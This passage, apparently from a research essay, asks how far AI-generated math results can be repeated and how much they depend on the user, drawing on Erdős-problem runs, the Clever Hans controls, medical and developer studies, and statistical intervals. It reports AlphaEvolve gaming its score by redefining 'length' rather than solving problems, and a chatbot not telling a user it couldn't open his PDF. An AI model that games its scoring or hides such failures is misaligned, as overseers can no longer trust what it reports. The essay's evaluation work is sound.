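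Kevin Barreto and Liam Price obtained the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. They had earlier given batches of Erdős problems to GPT-5.2. Brian confirmed the solution and plans to write it up for publication. He had wondered whether the approach might be possible, but it had seemed hard to work out.

Epoch then finished building an automated set-up for the benchmark and ran six other models on the problem, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Opus 4.6 solved it once. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking never solved it. The solution is very unlikely to have depended on anything special in Barreto and Price's prompts, since models from three companies solved the problem without them.

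However, the runs repeated a smaller result than the original. A model had to submit a Python program that takes n and prints a suitable hypergraph, and Epoch did not check whether the successful models could write a self-contained proof that the construction works in general. The runs also do not measure the reliability of the original demonstration, because GPT-5.4 Pro was not among the models. In its prompt, Epoch asked for an improvement by a constant factor and gave n = 15 as a size where it must already appear. This is a fair way to state the task, but it also suggests that such an improvement exists and that a model can look for it in small cases. The runs came after the first solution, and Epoch does not report their search settings, so a reader can't completely rule out that a model found the answer online.

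On 31 July 2026 Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because it had decided that the problem was not notable enough, regardless of what the AI solution contained. The removal does not affect whether the result is correct or repeatable, and Brian still called the problem very interesting. But it weakens any headline that used the benchmark's name to suggest that the problem was important.

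### Eight trials on the sum-product conjecture

The sum-product conjecture concerns whether a set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products when its members are combined in pairs. If a number can also be paired with itself, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The powers of 2 from 1 to 512 have only 19 different products but 55 different sums, the most that any ten numbers can have. Erdős conjectured in the 1970s that every large set A has close to |A|² different sums, close to |A|² different products, or both, where |A| is the number of members.

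In May 2026, Bloom, Sawin and colleagues published *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*. They constructed sets A of real numbers for which the number of distinct sums and the number of distinct products both stay below |A|^(2−c), where c is a tiny positive constant. The conjecture may still hold for whole numbers. OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture had inspired them to try. They used GPT-5.5 Pro as a sounding board in the early stages, and it suggested one short lemma, but they describe the proof as almost entirely human-generated.

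Two months later, Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, tested whether the same model could have found a disproof alone. A disproof was already public when his paper appeared, but the model couldn't have copied it because he used a version dated 23 April, with web search and all other tools switched off. That version also predates the announcement of the unit distance counterexample.

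Each trial consisted of three fixed messages. The model was first given the theorem and asked for the most promising approach and a list of any remaining gaps. It was then asked for a complete proof, and finally asked to look for errors in that proof and present a corrected version. Seven of the eight trials produced a correct proof. In the other, the model started with the wrong approach and never recovered, but its answer clearly identified the missing step.

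#### How much guidance the prompts contained

The second and third messages are neutral requests to continue, since they mention nothing specific to this problem and the script sent them regardless of the previous reply.

The first message and the standing instructions state the theorem in its true direction, say that it disproves the conjecture, and add that mathematicians have recently proved and accepted it. This is a substantial hint for a conjecture that had stood for 50 years. Huang acknowledges the hint about the direction and argues that asking for a proof and a disproof in separate runs would remove it, with about twice as much computation.

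That estimate may be too low. The assurance that a proof exists could also make a model persist longer, as Barreto and Price found when they made problems sound easier than they were. Someone would also have to detect any false proof of the original conjecture. Trials without the assurance would settle this, but Huang did not run them. The seven successes support the claim that GPT-5.5 Pro can usually prove this theorem unaided once somebody states it, but they don't show that it would have doubted the conjecture.

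Even so, the trials removed a much larger hint. Bubeck had previously published a GPT-5.5 Pro session in which the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the model the proof of the unit distance result and told it to use the same approach. Huang describes that session as a human-guided test. The later trials show that the supplied proof wasn't essential, though a reader of the transcript could reasonably have thought it was.

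#### What the proofs had in common

All seven proofs use number systems that extend the fractions, as the numbers a + b√2 do, but with many more dimensions. Five of the proofs, like the human one, build A by multiplying members of two sets, U and P. U contains units, which are integers of the system (its counterparts to whole numbers) whose reciprocals are also integers of the system. For instance, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. P contains ordinary integers of the system.

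Four of these five, again like the human proof, use the fact that products of units give relatively few new units, at most C^d times as many in d dimensions, for some constant C. If different pairs from U and P rarely give the same product, A has about |U| × |P| members, and the number of products of two members of A is at most about

C^d |U| × |P|² = C^d |A|² / |U|.

When U is large enough, this is smaller than |A|² by a factor that grows exponentially with d. Since |A| also grows exponentially with d, that factor is a fixed power of |A|, as the theorem requires.

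The other two proofs don't use units. They take every integer of the system that falls inside a chosen region. Sums of two members fall in a region of the same shape that is wider only by a constant factor. Products fall in a much larger region, but with a suitable choice of shape it still contains fewer than |A|² integers, by a factor that grows exponentially with d. The variety of the seven proofs makes it less likely that the model was reciting a memorised text. Huang checked all the proofs himself, with some help from GPT-5.5 models in understanding them, and published them with the code and intermediate replies so that others can check them.

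### Work that goes into a protocol beforehand

Much of the human work can come before a run starts, as with the plans and instruction files that Zimmer and colleagues give their agents. In Viswanathan, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention*, GPT-5.6 Sol worked for about nine and a half hours on how many attention heads (a component of language models) are needed to compute a given function. It received no human input between the first prompt and its answer. The run repeated results that an earlier run had obtained, without access to that earlier run.

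The team had put considerable effort into defining the problem. In preliminary runs, the model declared the goal complete after making only small advances, so the team adapted the prompt that OpenAI had used for the cycle double cover conjecture. This is a sensible way to develop a protocol, but the preliminary runs count as attempts, and refining a prompt on one problem makes it fit that problem better than others. A cleaner test would run the final prompt, unchanged, on a problem that wasn't used to develop it.

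An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, came closer to this by letting other people choose the tasks. Seven experts proposed 18 research projects whose solutions they didn't know, and an automated pipeline attempted them without guidance. It solved five, and the experts who proposed them confirmed that the proofs were correct and original. The number of projects attempted is clear, although the paper does not give full details of all the failures because mathematicians are still working on some of the problems.

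In the same paper, An and colleagues explain why an unguided failure can make a model look weaker than it is. When working alone, the models sometimes changed the problem into an easier one or abandoned a sound plan at the first difficult step. An expert in a chat would notice either mistake and could correct it without supplying any mathematics. To do this without an expert, An and colleagues added components that check the problem statement word by word and decide whether to repair a proof or replace the plan. A protocol without such checks removes the expert's routine supervision along with the hints, so if the model fails, we can't tell whether it needed the supervision or the hints.

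### What four or eight runs can show

An exact 95% interval gives the range of success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. Its lower end is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which a result no better than this would occur 2.5% of the time. For seven successes in eight runs, the lower end solves

8p⁷(1 − p) + p⁸ = 0.025,

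which gives p = 47.3%. The upper end solves 1 − p⁸ = 0.025, which gives 99.7%. This method, due to Clopper and Pearson, assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

| Result | Observed rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro on the sum-product theorem, 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 47.3% to 99.7% |
| GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on the hypergraph problem, 2 of 4 | 50% | 6.8% to 93.2% |
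| Opus 4.6 on the hypergraph problem, 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.6% to 80.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 or Kimi K2.5 Thinking on the hypergraph problem, 0 of 4 | 0% | 0% to 60.2% |

Huang's result is much more informative than one success in one attempt, for which the same method gives an interval of 2.5% to 100% (the earlier bound of 5% was one-sided). But the model may still succeed nearly every time or only about half the time. The interval also applies only to this theorem, these prompts and this version of the model.

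Four runs are too few to rank models. The confidence interval for no successes in four runs extends to 60%, which includes the 50% that GPT-5.4 achieved. A model that solves the problem a quarter of the time will fail all four runs 32% of the time, and two such models would get different scores in about two-thirds of comparisons.

GPT-5.4 solved the problem in two of its four runs, and GPT-5.2 in none of its four. If the two models were equally good and two of the eight runs succeeded, both successes would come from GPT-5.4 21% of the time. With so few runs, only a result of four successes to none would be convincing, since it would occur by chance in one case out of 70. To reliably distinguish a 50% success rate from a 25% one, an evaluator would need nearly 60 runs of each model.

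When the runs are pooled, the three models that solved the problem did so in 5 of 12 runs, and the other three in 0 of 12. If success had nothing to do with the group, all five successes would fall in the first group about 2% of the time. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests if the groups were defined by the results, but Epoch says it added the second group to find out which model was the first that could solve the problem. So there is some evidence that the later models were better as a group, but little about which model was the first to have a reasonable chance of solving the problem.

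### When the questioner knows the answer

People can supply an answer without meaning to and without anyone present noticing. The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Its owner, von Osten, sincerely believed he had taught it to think. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes testing this belief by varying what the questioner knew.

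In one test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the sum. Hans gave the right answer in 3 of 31 trials, and in 29 of 31 when they repeated the questions knowing the answers. With number cards, Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time when the questioner did not.

Pfungst alternated the two conditions, which ruled out the objection that the horse was tired or confused by an unfamiliar procedure. Evaluators should likewise alternate guided and unguided runs, because a provider may change the model from one week to the next.

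Large blinders then showed that Hans needed to see the questioner. It was right in 89% of trials when it could and 6% when it certainly couldn't. Pfungst eventually identified the cue. Questioners leaned slightly forward after asking, and the horse began to tap. When it reached the right number, they involuntarily jerked their heads up by a very small amount, and it stopped. (Some later accounts attribute the cue to breathing, which Pfungst tested and found to make no difference.)

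Hans therefore only had to tap, and the questioner decided when the taps made an answer. An expert who already knows the solution can do much the same in a chat by rejecting replies until the right one appears. With yes-or-no questions, this alone can produce a perfect score.

Facilitated communication raised a similar question about people. A facilitator supports the hand or arm of a person with a disability who points to letters or types. The messages often seemed to reveal unexpected literacy, but it was unclear who had written them. In a message-passing test, the person sees or hears something while the facilitator is absent, and the pair then try to type what it was. In a stricter version, each is shown a picture without knowing what the other sees. If the pictures differ and the typed word names the facilitator's, the facilitator must have chosen the word.

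The review *Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014) found unequivocal evidence in such controlled studies that the facilitators were the authors. Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues searched for later experiments on authorship and found none (*Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*). They explain that analysing the content of the messages can't show who wrote them, because it assumes that the person with the disability did. Analysing the creativity of a model's proof has the same weakness if nobody has established whether the model or the expert supplied the idea.

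The ape-language projects of the 1960s and 1970s illustrate another problem, selective anecdotes. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) recount this history in *Lessons from a Chimp* to criticise research on whether AI systems covertly pursue their own goals. In one famous example, a chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers recorded such impressive moments without working out how often they would happen by chance.

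The psychologist Herb Terrace had expected his chimpanzee, Nim, to succeed, but when he recorded all of Nim's interactions with trainers and analysed the videos, he found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the appropriate signs. Summerfield and colleagues recommend using controls and counting how often a behaviour occurs. They accept that an anecdote can illustrate what a model may do, but argue that only replication can distinguish a stable tendency from an accident of the circumstances.

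#### Where the comparison fails

The number Hans tapped was useless as evidence once Pfungst showed that it came from the questioner. Specialists can check a written proof, however, regardless of who prompted the model. If the expert supplied every idea, a correct proof still solves the problem, and only the claim about the model's contribution is false. The comparison with Hans therefore matters much more for claims about the model's autonomy than for the correctness of a result.

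Nobody knew the polynomial construction when Gowers began his session, so neither he nor Rajagopal could have steered the model towards an answer they already had. They could still have helped by rejecting bad directions and asking useful questions. Lupsasca already had the black-hole symmetries, so his position was much closer to that of von Osten, who knew the answers to the questions he asked his horse.

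The number of possible answers also matters. Someone who can only say "stop" can pick out the number 7 from a series of taps, but can pick out a ten-page proof only if the model writes one. In a chat, the model receives only text and files, so its cues are in the transcript, provided that the transcript includes any saved memory. Pfungst, by contrast, had to detect head movements that other observers often couldn't see.

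### Obstacles to repetition

The simplest obstacle is that the model may no longer be available. When Epoch tried to find the first model able to solve the hypergraph problem, it could not run Gemini 3 Pro because that model had been deprecated. Success with a stronger successor doesn't show that the original result was repeatable. Huang could test the original model because OpenAI still offered a date-stamped version of it through its API.

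Once a solution is published, later models can find it online or absorb it in training. Turning off search prevents only the first. A clean test needs a model trained before the solution appeared, as in Huang's trials, but developers gradually withdraw such models. Anyone who wants to repeat a published result cleanly may therefore have only months to do so. Changing the problem slightly can extend that period, but a model that solves the variant may still be relying on the published method.

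The resources needed to repeat a result depend mostly on how long each run takes and who has to check it. Huang's trials used about 132,000 tokens of reasoning each, or just over a million in total, though he does not give a price. Eight repetitions of the nine-and-a-half-hour run by Viswanathan and colleagues would take more than three days if run one after another. Eight attempts at the price of Astra's successful benchmark attempt on Erdős Problem 74 would cost about $1,750. Someone also has to read every proof unless a program can check it.

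Guided sessions are even harder to repeat, because each one takes the expert's time. A second session with the same expert is also a poor test of the first, because the expert now knows the answer.

The best time to run the unguided version is before publication, while the model is available and the solution is still private. An expert can take the task statement from the first prompt, remove anything learned during the session, fix the budget and the scoring rule, and start eight fresh runs. If all eight succeed, the success rate is probably above 63%. If all eight fail, the rate is probably below 37%, and the published account should say that the original success depended on the expert, the longer conversation or a lucky run.

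## Comparing what different users obtain from the same model

Even a complete transcript of one expert's demonstration can't show whether somebody else would have got the same result. Two blog posts from 2026 come closer to showing this, because two people gave the same problem to the same model and only one of them got a solution.

### Conitzer's open problem

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer presented two open problems in 2015 and has since suggested them to various people, but has not received a solution. The first is how to compute the optimal deterministic budget-balanced mechanism. A mechanism is a rule that turns people's reported preferences into a decision and a set of payments, and it is budget-balanced if the payments add up to zero. Conitzer writes in *More on AI and math* that he tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on both problems before posting them on his blog, and that it solved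 neither.

In Conitzer's session on the first problem, the model couldn't open the PDF he had linked to. It didn't tell him this, and spent a long time on its guess at the problem, which was a different question that one of his early papers had already answered. He had said that he was busy and wanted it to triple-check its work before coming back to him, which may have kept it on the wrong problem for longer. Once it had the right problem, it made about as much progress as he would have expected from a very competent PhD student in a week.

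Conitzer's colleague Ryan O'Donnell later sent him a solution, also from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. According to Conitzer's follow-up post, *Even more on AI and math*, the model found it on O'Donnell's first try, after running for nearly an hour. O'Donnell is a theoretical computer scientist but doesn't work in the problem's area. He had suggested that the model first try to prove the problem NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems that have no known fast method, so a proof of NP-hardness is normally a reason to stop looking for a fast method.

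| | Conitzer | O'Donnell |
|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | A link to a PDF, which the model couldn't open at first | Not reported |
| Suggested direction | None reported, though he was partly hoping for an algorithm | Try NP-hardness first |
| Other instructions | Triple-check before replying | Not reported |
| Running time | Not reported; part of it went on the wrong problem | Nearly an hour |
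| Knowledge of the area | Posed the problem and works in the area | Works in another area of theoretical computer science |
| Result | Partial progress | A proof of more than seven pages |

Conitzer's explanation is that O'Donnell is apparently better at prompting. That may be right, but the two cases differ in too many ways to show it. The hint about NP-hardness pointed the model towards one of the two likely ways of resolving the problem. The other was presumably an efficient algorithm. Separate runs in each direction, as Huang suggested for the sum-product theorem, would have covered both, so the hint may have saved no more than one extra run. But if the model rarely pursues a hardness proof for long unless somebody suggests it, the hint may have been essential.

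Chance could also explain the difference. If each man had a 40% chance of success, their results would differ 48% of the time. Conitzer had invited his readers to try the problems, and nobody knows how many did. If many did, one of them could have succeeded by luck and looked like an unusually good prompter.

The two men may not have been using quite the same system. When they later asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to criticise a proof that Conitzer had written, his copy tended to compliment him more, while O'Donnell's tended to point out more places where the proof should be more precise. This difference could be chance too, or the accounts may have had different saved memories or personal instructions.

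Some of these explanations are easy to test. An evaluator could prepare both men's first prompts with and without the hint, then run each of the four versions ten times with the problem pasted in and memory and web search turned off. If each run took as long as O'Donnell's, all 40 would take less than 40 hours of model time. The results would show how much the hint and the wording mattered on this problem, but testing whether O'Donnell is generally good at choosing hints would take many more problems.

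### Prompting, field knowledge and recognising a right answer

"Prompting skills" can refer to several abilities that don't always go together:

- Skill in prompting is knowing how to state a task for a particular model, what the model tends to do well, and when to start again.
- Skill in the field is knowing the methods, the earlier work and which questions are promising.
- Skill in recognising a correct answer is being able to tell a sound answer from one that only looks sound.

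O'Donnell suggested NP-hardness because he felt the model was probably better at such proofs. That judgment relied on knowledge of the model, but he also had to know the field well enough to see that the problem might be NP-hard. Conitzer knew the area better, but this didn't get him a solution.

Both of them had difficulty recognising that the solution was correct. Conitzer found the proof hard to follow even though it is in his own research area. He and O'Donnell had the model look for faults in the proof and check many examples, and it found no faults. Conitzer eventually decided that it would be easier to prove the result himself than to understand the model's proof. His two-page proof establishes a slightly stronger result. It is good evidence that the model's conclusion is true, but it doesn't verify each step of the model's argument.

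Liam Price, whose work with Kevin Barreto was discussed earlier, had a very different mix of skills. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that he was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics, and got a new proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt. The problem concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {4, 6, 9}. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(n log n) for every member n, and conjectured that the highest possible score falls toward 1 as the members get larger. Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford University, had proved a related conjecture in his doctoral work but got stuck on this one.

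Price did not know this history and could see only that the answer looked right, so he sent it to Barreto, a second-year mathematics undergraduate, who realised that it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said that an expert had to sift through it to understand the argument. He and Terence Tao then produced a shorter version that makes the main idea clearer. If Price had not known anyone who could judge the proof, it might have gone unnoticed.

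Price was an amateur in mathematics, but he and Barreto had been giving Erdős problems to models for months and had learned how to word them. He had also tried other problems, so the single prompt was one of many. Scientific American doesn't give the number.

His lack of training may have helped. Tao told the magazine that everyone who had worked on the problem started with the same standard moves and went slightly wrong at the first one. The model used a formula that was well known in related parts of mathematics but that nobody had thought to apply here. A specialist might have put the standard first move in the prompt and led the model into the same mistake. We can't tell from one case, but this possibility is a reason to doubt that users who know more about the field will always get better results.

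### Members of the public with medical questions

A comparison of two or three people cannot separate skill from luck. Larger studies have given participants the same models, though mostly for tasks easier than open problems. Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each person one or two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

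Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a health website. They collected 600 responses from each group between August and October 2024. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, without a user.

The models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly worse than the control group. The gap was smaller for the course of action, which the models alone got right in 56.3% of cases. Their users got it right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

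GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 66% of its conversations, Llama 3 in 67% and Command R+ in 73%. So roughly a quarter of the correct answers were lost because the model never gave them to that user, and at least another third because the user didn't include them in the final answer. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message left out important information, and only seven of these users added symptoms later.

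Participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. The models proposed an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. They failed to recognise correct answers, and would have done so even with excellent prompts.

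The comparison probably overstates the loss on naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones. This favours long lists, and participants wrote short ones. The scoring can't explain the lower figures for the course of action, since everyone had to choose exactly one.

The study provides less evidence about how much individual users differ, because nobody did more than two scenarios. A participant who got both right may have been skilled or may have had two easy scenarios. Small differences in wording could also matter a great deal. Two users sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed on the brain, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

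Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the patient in place of a real person. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57% of the time, much more often than real people did. They also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients were right or all ten were wrong. An evaluator who relied on simulated users instead of recruiting people would overestimate how well users do and miss most of the differences between them.

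### Experienced developers

Members of the public lack medical training, so the loss might be smaller when users know the field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of expert users by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, and the trial randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most worked in Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, and mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

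Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had done so by 20%. Bubeck's and Ryu's estimates of how long their results would have taken without a model are the same kind of judgement. The trial doesn't show that Bubeck and Ryu were wrong, since their work was very different, but an expert's sincere impression can be mistaken even about whether the model helped.

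Becker and colleagues estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, but this split is no evidence that some developers use AI better than others. Each developer did only about 15 tasks, so the individual estimates are very uncertain. The confidence interval for the whole group implies a standard error of about 0.08 on a logarithmic scale. For one developer with a sixteenth of the tasks, it would be about four times as large, or 0.32. If AI had slowed every developer by exactly 19%, about 29% of them would still have appeared faster with AI by chance, which is close to the 25% who weren't slower in the study. This is a rough calculation that assumes each developer did the same number of tasks, and it doesn't rule out real differences between them.

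The trial also shows how one skilled user's results can mislead. Experience with Cursor made no clear difference during the first 50 hours, but the one developer with more than 50 hours was about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that practice might eventually help. After the paper appeared online, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, said they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours before the study. Including this developer reduced the estimated speedup for highly experienced users from about 25% to about zero.

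People skilled in a field can gain less from a model because they need less help. AI slowed the developers down more on the kinds of task they knew well, and one said that AI could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialised part of the code. An expert may therefore be more likely than a novice to succeed with the model but gain less from it.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. It covered more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and the new developers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

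METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial probably missed many of the people and tasks with the largest gains, and enthusiastic users like these are the most likely to publish a demonstration.

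A survey can include people who would refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking mainly how much more value they created with AI rather than how much time they saved. Value and time saved can differ if people take on work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive display of their data. But survey answers are self-reports, and developers in the first trial were wrong about the direction of the effect.

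### Novices in a biology laboratory

Prompting skill may matter more for people who know little about the task. In Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. All had four hours of training in using language models. They were then randomly assigned to two groups: 77 could use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet.

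Four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. With only nine successes, the trial could detect only a very large effect. The models may have helped with intermediate steps. In cell culture, the core task that people completed most often, 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% without them. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

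Participants' use of the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, and 40% never uploaded an image. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful. Earlier experience with biology or language models also didn't clearly change the benefit of access to the models.

These findings only weakly support the view that users hardly differ. The estimate for heavier use was positive, and its interval was wide enough to include a large advantage. The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so it couldn't compare novices with specialists. Token counts measure how much people used a model, not how well.

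Hong and colleagues suggest that their results differ from successful demonstrations with trained researchers because novices can't tell when a reply is wrong or incomplete and don't know what to ask next. Results from molecular cloning, one of the core tasks, fit this explanation. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Participants who had access to the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those who didn't, but requested the correct ones about as often. Testing the explanation properly would require a group of trained biologists to do the same tasks with the same models.

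### How much experts differ

A study has to observe the same user on many tasks to separate the user's skill from luck. METR's second trial averaged about 14 tasks per developer and had more developers than the first. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the second trial's data to estimate directly how the effect of AI differed between developers. The method estimates a separate effect for each developer but pulls these estimates towards the average, which reduces the influence of a few lucky or unlucky tasks.

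AI sped the developers up by 7% on average, and the largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. If these figures are right, someone who read only the most successful developer's account would overestimate the average speedup by a factor of more than three. But TFD didn't calculate the uncertainty, and its analysis can't account for the enthusiastic users who stayed out of the trial. Some of the variation comes from the tasks. TFD estimates a speedup of 12% on tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour and 5% on the rest, though TFD chose the one-hour threshold partly because it made the difference larger.

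These percentages don't tell us how often other mathematicians would have obtained Gowers's result. A developer who takes 25% less time still completes the same task as the others, but a mathematician who overlooks the right approach may get nothing. Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied experts doing work closer to Gowers's. They gave 11 academic mathematicians three months with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score on a test that the user defines. The mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments, or about 200 each, and published several papers from them.

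Participants spent much of their effort learning how the system behaves. AlphaEvolve often found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In one case it created a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it. Participants learned to close such loopholes, and to give partial credit where an all-or-nothing score gave the search no direction. They typically started with short experiments and revised them before starting a run of several days.

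Bäuerle and colleagues conclude that using such systems well takes tacit knowledge, which people acquire through direct experience and can't easily write down as rules. This suggests that a mathematician's tenth project with AlphaEvolve would go better than the first, but interviews and usage logs can't show by how much. The mathematicians also chose their own problems, so a count of each person's successes would depend on the difficulty of the problems as well as on skill.

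### Whether stronger models shrink the differences

Prompting skill makes no difference on a problem that a model solves every time, however the request is worded. On harder problems, a better model can widen the gap in success rates between users. This can happen even if one user's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are always twice another's.

| Less skilled user | More skilled user | Difference |
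|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 point |
| 20% | 33% | 13 points |
| 50% | 67% | 17 points |
| 80% | 89% | 9 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

As models improve, a given task moves down the table. The difference between the two users' results first grows and then shrinks, even though their relative skill stays the same. Experts looking for a striking result tend to choose problems that a model can only just solve, and these are often in the middle of the table, where that difference is largest.

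Some evidence suggests that skill in prompting and expertise in the field already matter less than they did. Hobbyists and undergraduates produced most of the new results on Erdős problems up to the spring of 2026. Models from three companies solved the hypergraph problem without Price and Barreto's prompts. OpenAI said that nearly all of its 722 manuscripts came from a single prompt. Software can also pass on what experienced users have learned. The AlphaEvolve interface includes an assistant that sets up experiments in ways the developers know work well, and another that looks for common loopholes. One participant said they would have got nowhere if they had needed to write the code themselves.

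In one respect, wrong answers may also be getting easier to recognise. Conitzer noticed that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro reported that it hadn't solved his problems, whereas earlier models tended to present a wrong proof. A user who can't check a proof benefits greatly from a model that doesn't produce false ones.

Conitzer and O'Donnell got different results from one of the strongest models available at the time, and the correct answer was so hard to read that a specialist preferred to write his own proof. Price needed a series of increasingly expert readers. As models produce longer arguments on harder questions, fewer people can check them without help, so differences between users in recognising a correct answer may grow while differences in prompting shrink. Computer-checkable proofs in Lean would reduce this problem in mathematics, but most medical questions have no equivalent.

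The medical study also shows that a high success rate for the model alone doesn't guarantee similar results for its users. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, but the rate was 60 percentage points lower when people used them. Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024 and say it is unclear whether the gains of newer models will reach real users. A newer model might ask for missing symptoms or state its conclusion more clearly. If it only knows more medicine, users' results will still depend on what they tell it and what they do with its answer.

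None of these studies gave the same users comparable tasks with an older and a newer model, which would be the most direct way to find out whether the differences between users are shrinking. Such a trial would avoid METR's main difficulty, because nobody would have to work without AI. It would have to include tasks that the newer model doesn't always solve, or the differences would disappear simply because the tasks were too easy.

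## Deciding how many experts to sample and how to choose them

To find out whether Gowers's experience carries over to other mathematicians, researchers have to give them the model. How many mathematicians to sample and how to choose them depends on whether the researchers want to know the best result any expert can obtain, the result a typical expert obtains, or the result members of a specific group obtain.

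### Choosing the target

To show that a model can do something, or to tell a company what a skilled attacker could do with its model, the evaluator should aim for the best result by looking for the most capable users and giving them plenty of time. A random sample would be inefficient, because most people in it won't be among the best.

A typical expert's result is an average or median over a population. To estimate it, the evaluator has to define the population and draw people from it at random. "Mathematicians" could mean everyone with a doctorate in the subject or everyone who published a combinatorics paper last year, and the typical result may differ between the two groups.

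A stated group is a population with a list of members, such as one university department. If the group is small, everyone can take part, so the choice of experts adds no uncertainty. In a larger group, the evaluator may need to weight the results. Suppose 80% of a department's mathematicians are doctoral students and 20% are professors, and the evaluator recruits five of each. If the students succeed in 30% of attempts and the professors in 60%, the plain average is 45%, but weighting by each group's share of the department gives 36%.

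The best and average results can differ widely even in the same data. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers, written by 49 mathematicians. The company Surge AI put every question to three models 20 times. Claude Opus 4.7 was right in 15% of its runs, but it answered 44 of the 100 questions correctly at least once. No expert guided these runs, but 20 experts who each tried the same questions once could produce a similar gap. Either figure could accurately be reported as the share the model solved, so a reader would need to know whether the evaluator meant to estimate the best result or the average.

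### Estimating an average

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and early 1970s, mainly for educational and psychological tests. A pupil's essay mark, for example, depends on the pupil, the topic and the examiner. The theory separates these sources of variation so that a test designer can decide whether to add topics or examiners.

The same method works for experts who use a language model. Suppose experts and tasks are crossed, which means that every expert attempts every task. The variance of the average success rate is then

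σ²_E/n_E + σ²_T/n_T + σ²_ET/(n_E n_T) + σ²_R/(n_E n_T n_R).

The four variances measure how much experts differ in overall success (σ²_E), how much tasks differ in difficulty (σ²_T), how much particular experts suit particular tasks (σ²_ET), and how much luck affects a single attempt (σ²_R). Each of the n_E experts attempts each of the n_T tasks n_R times. The square root of the total is the standard error, the typical distance between the study's average and the true average.

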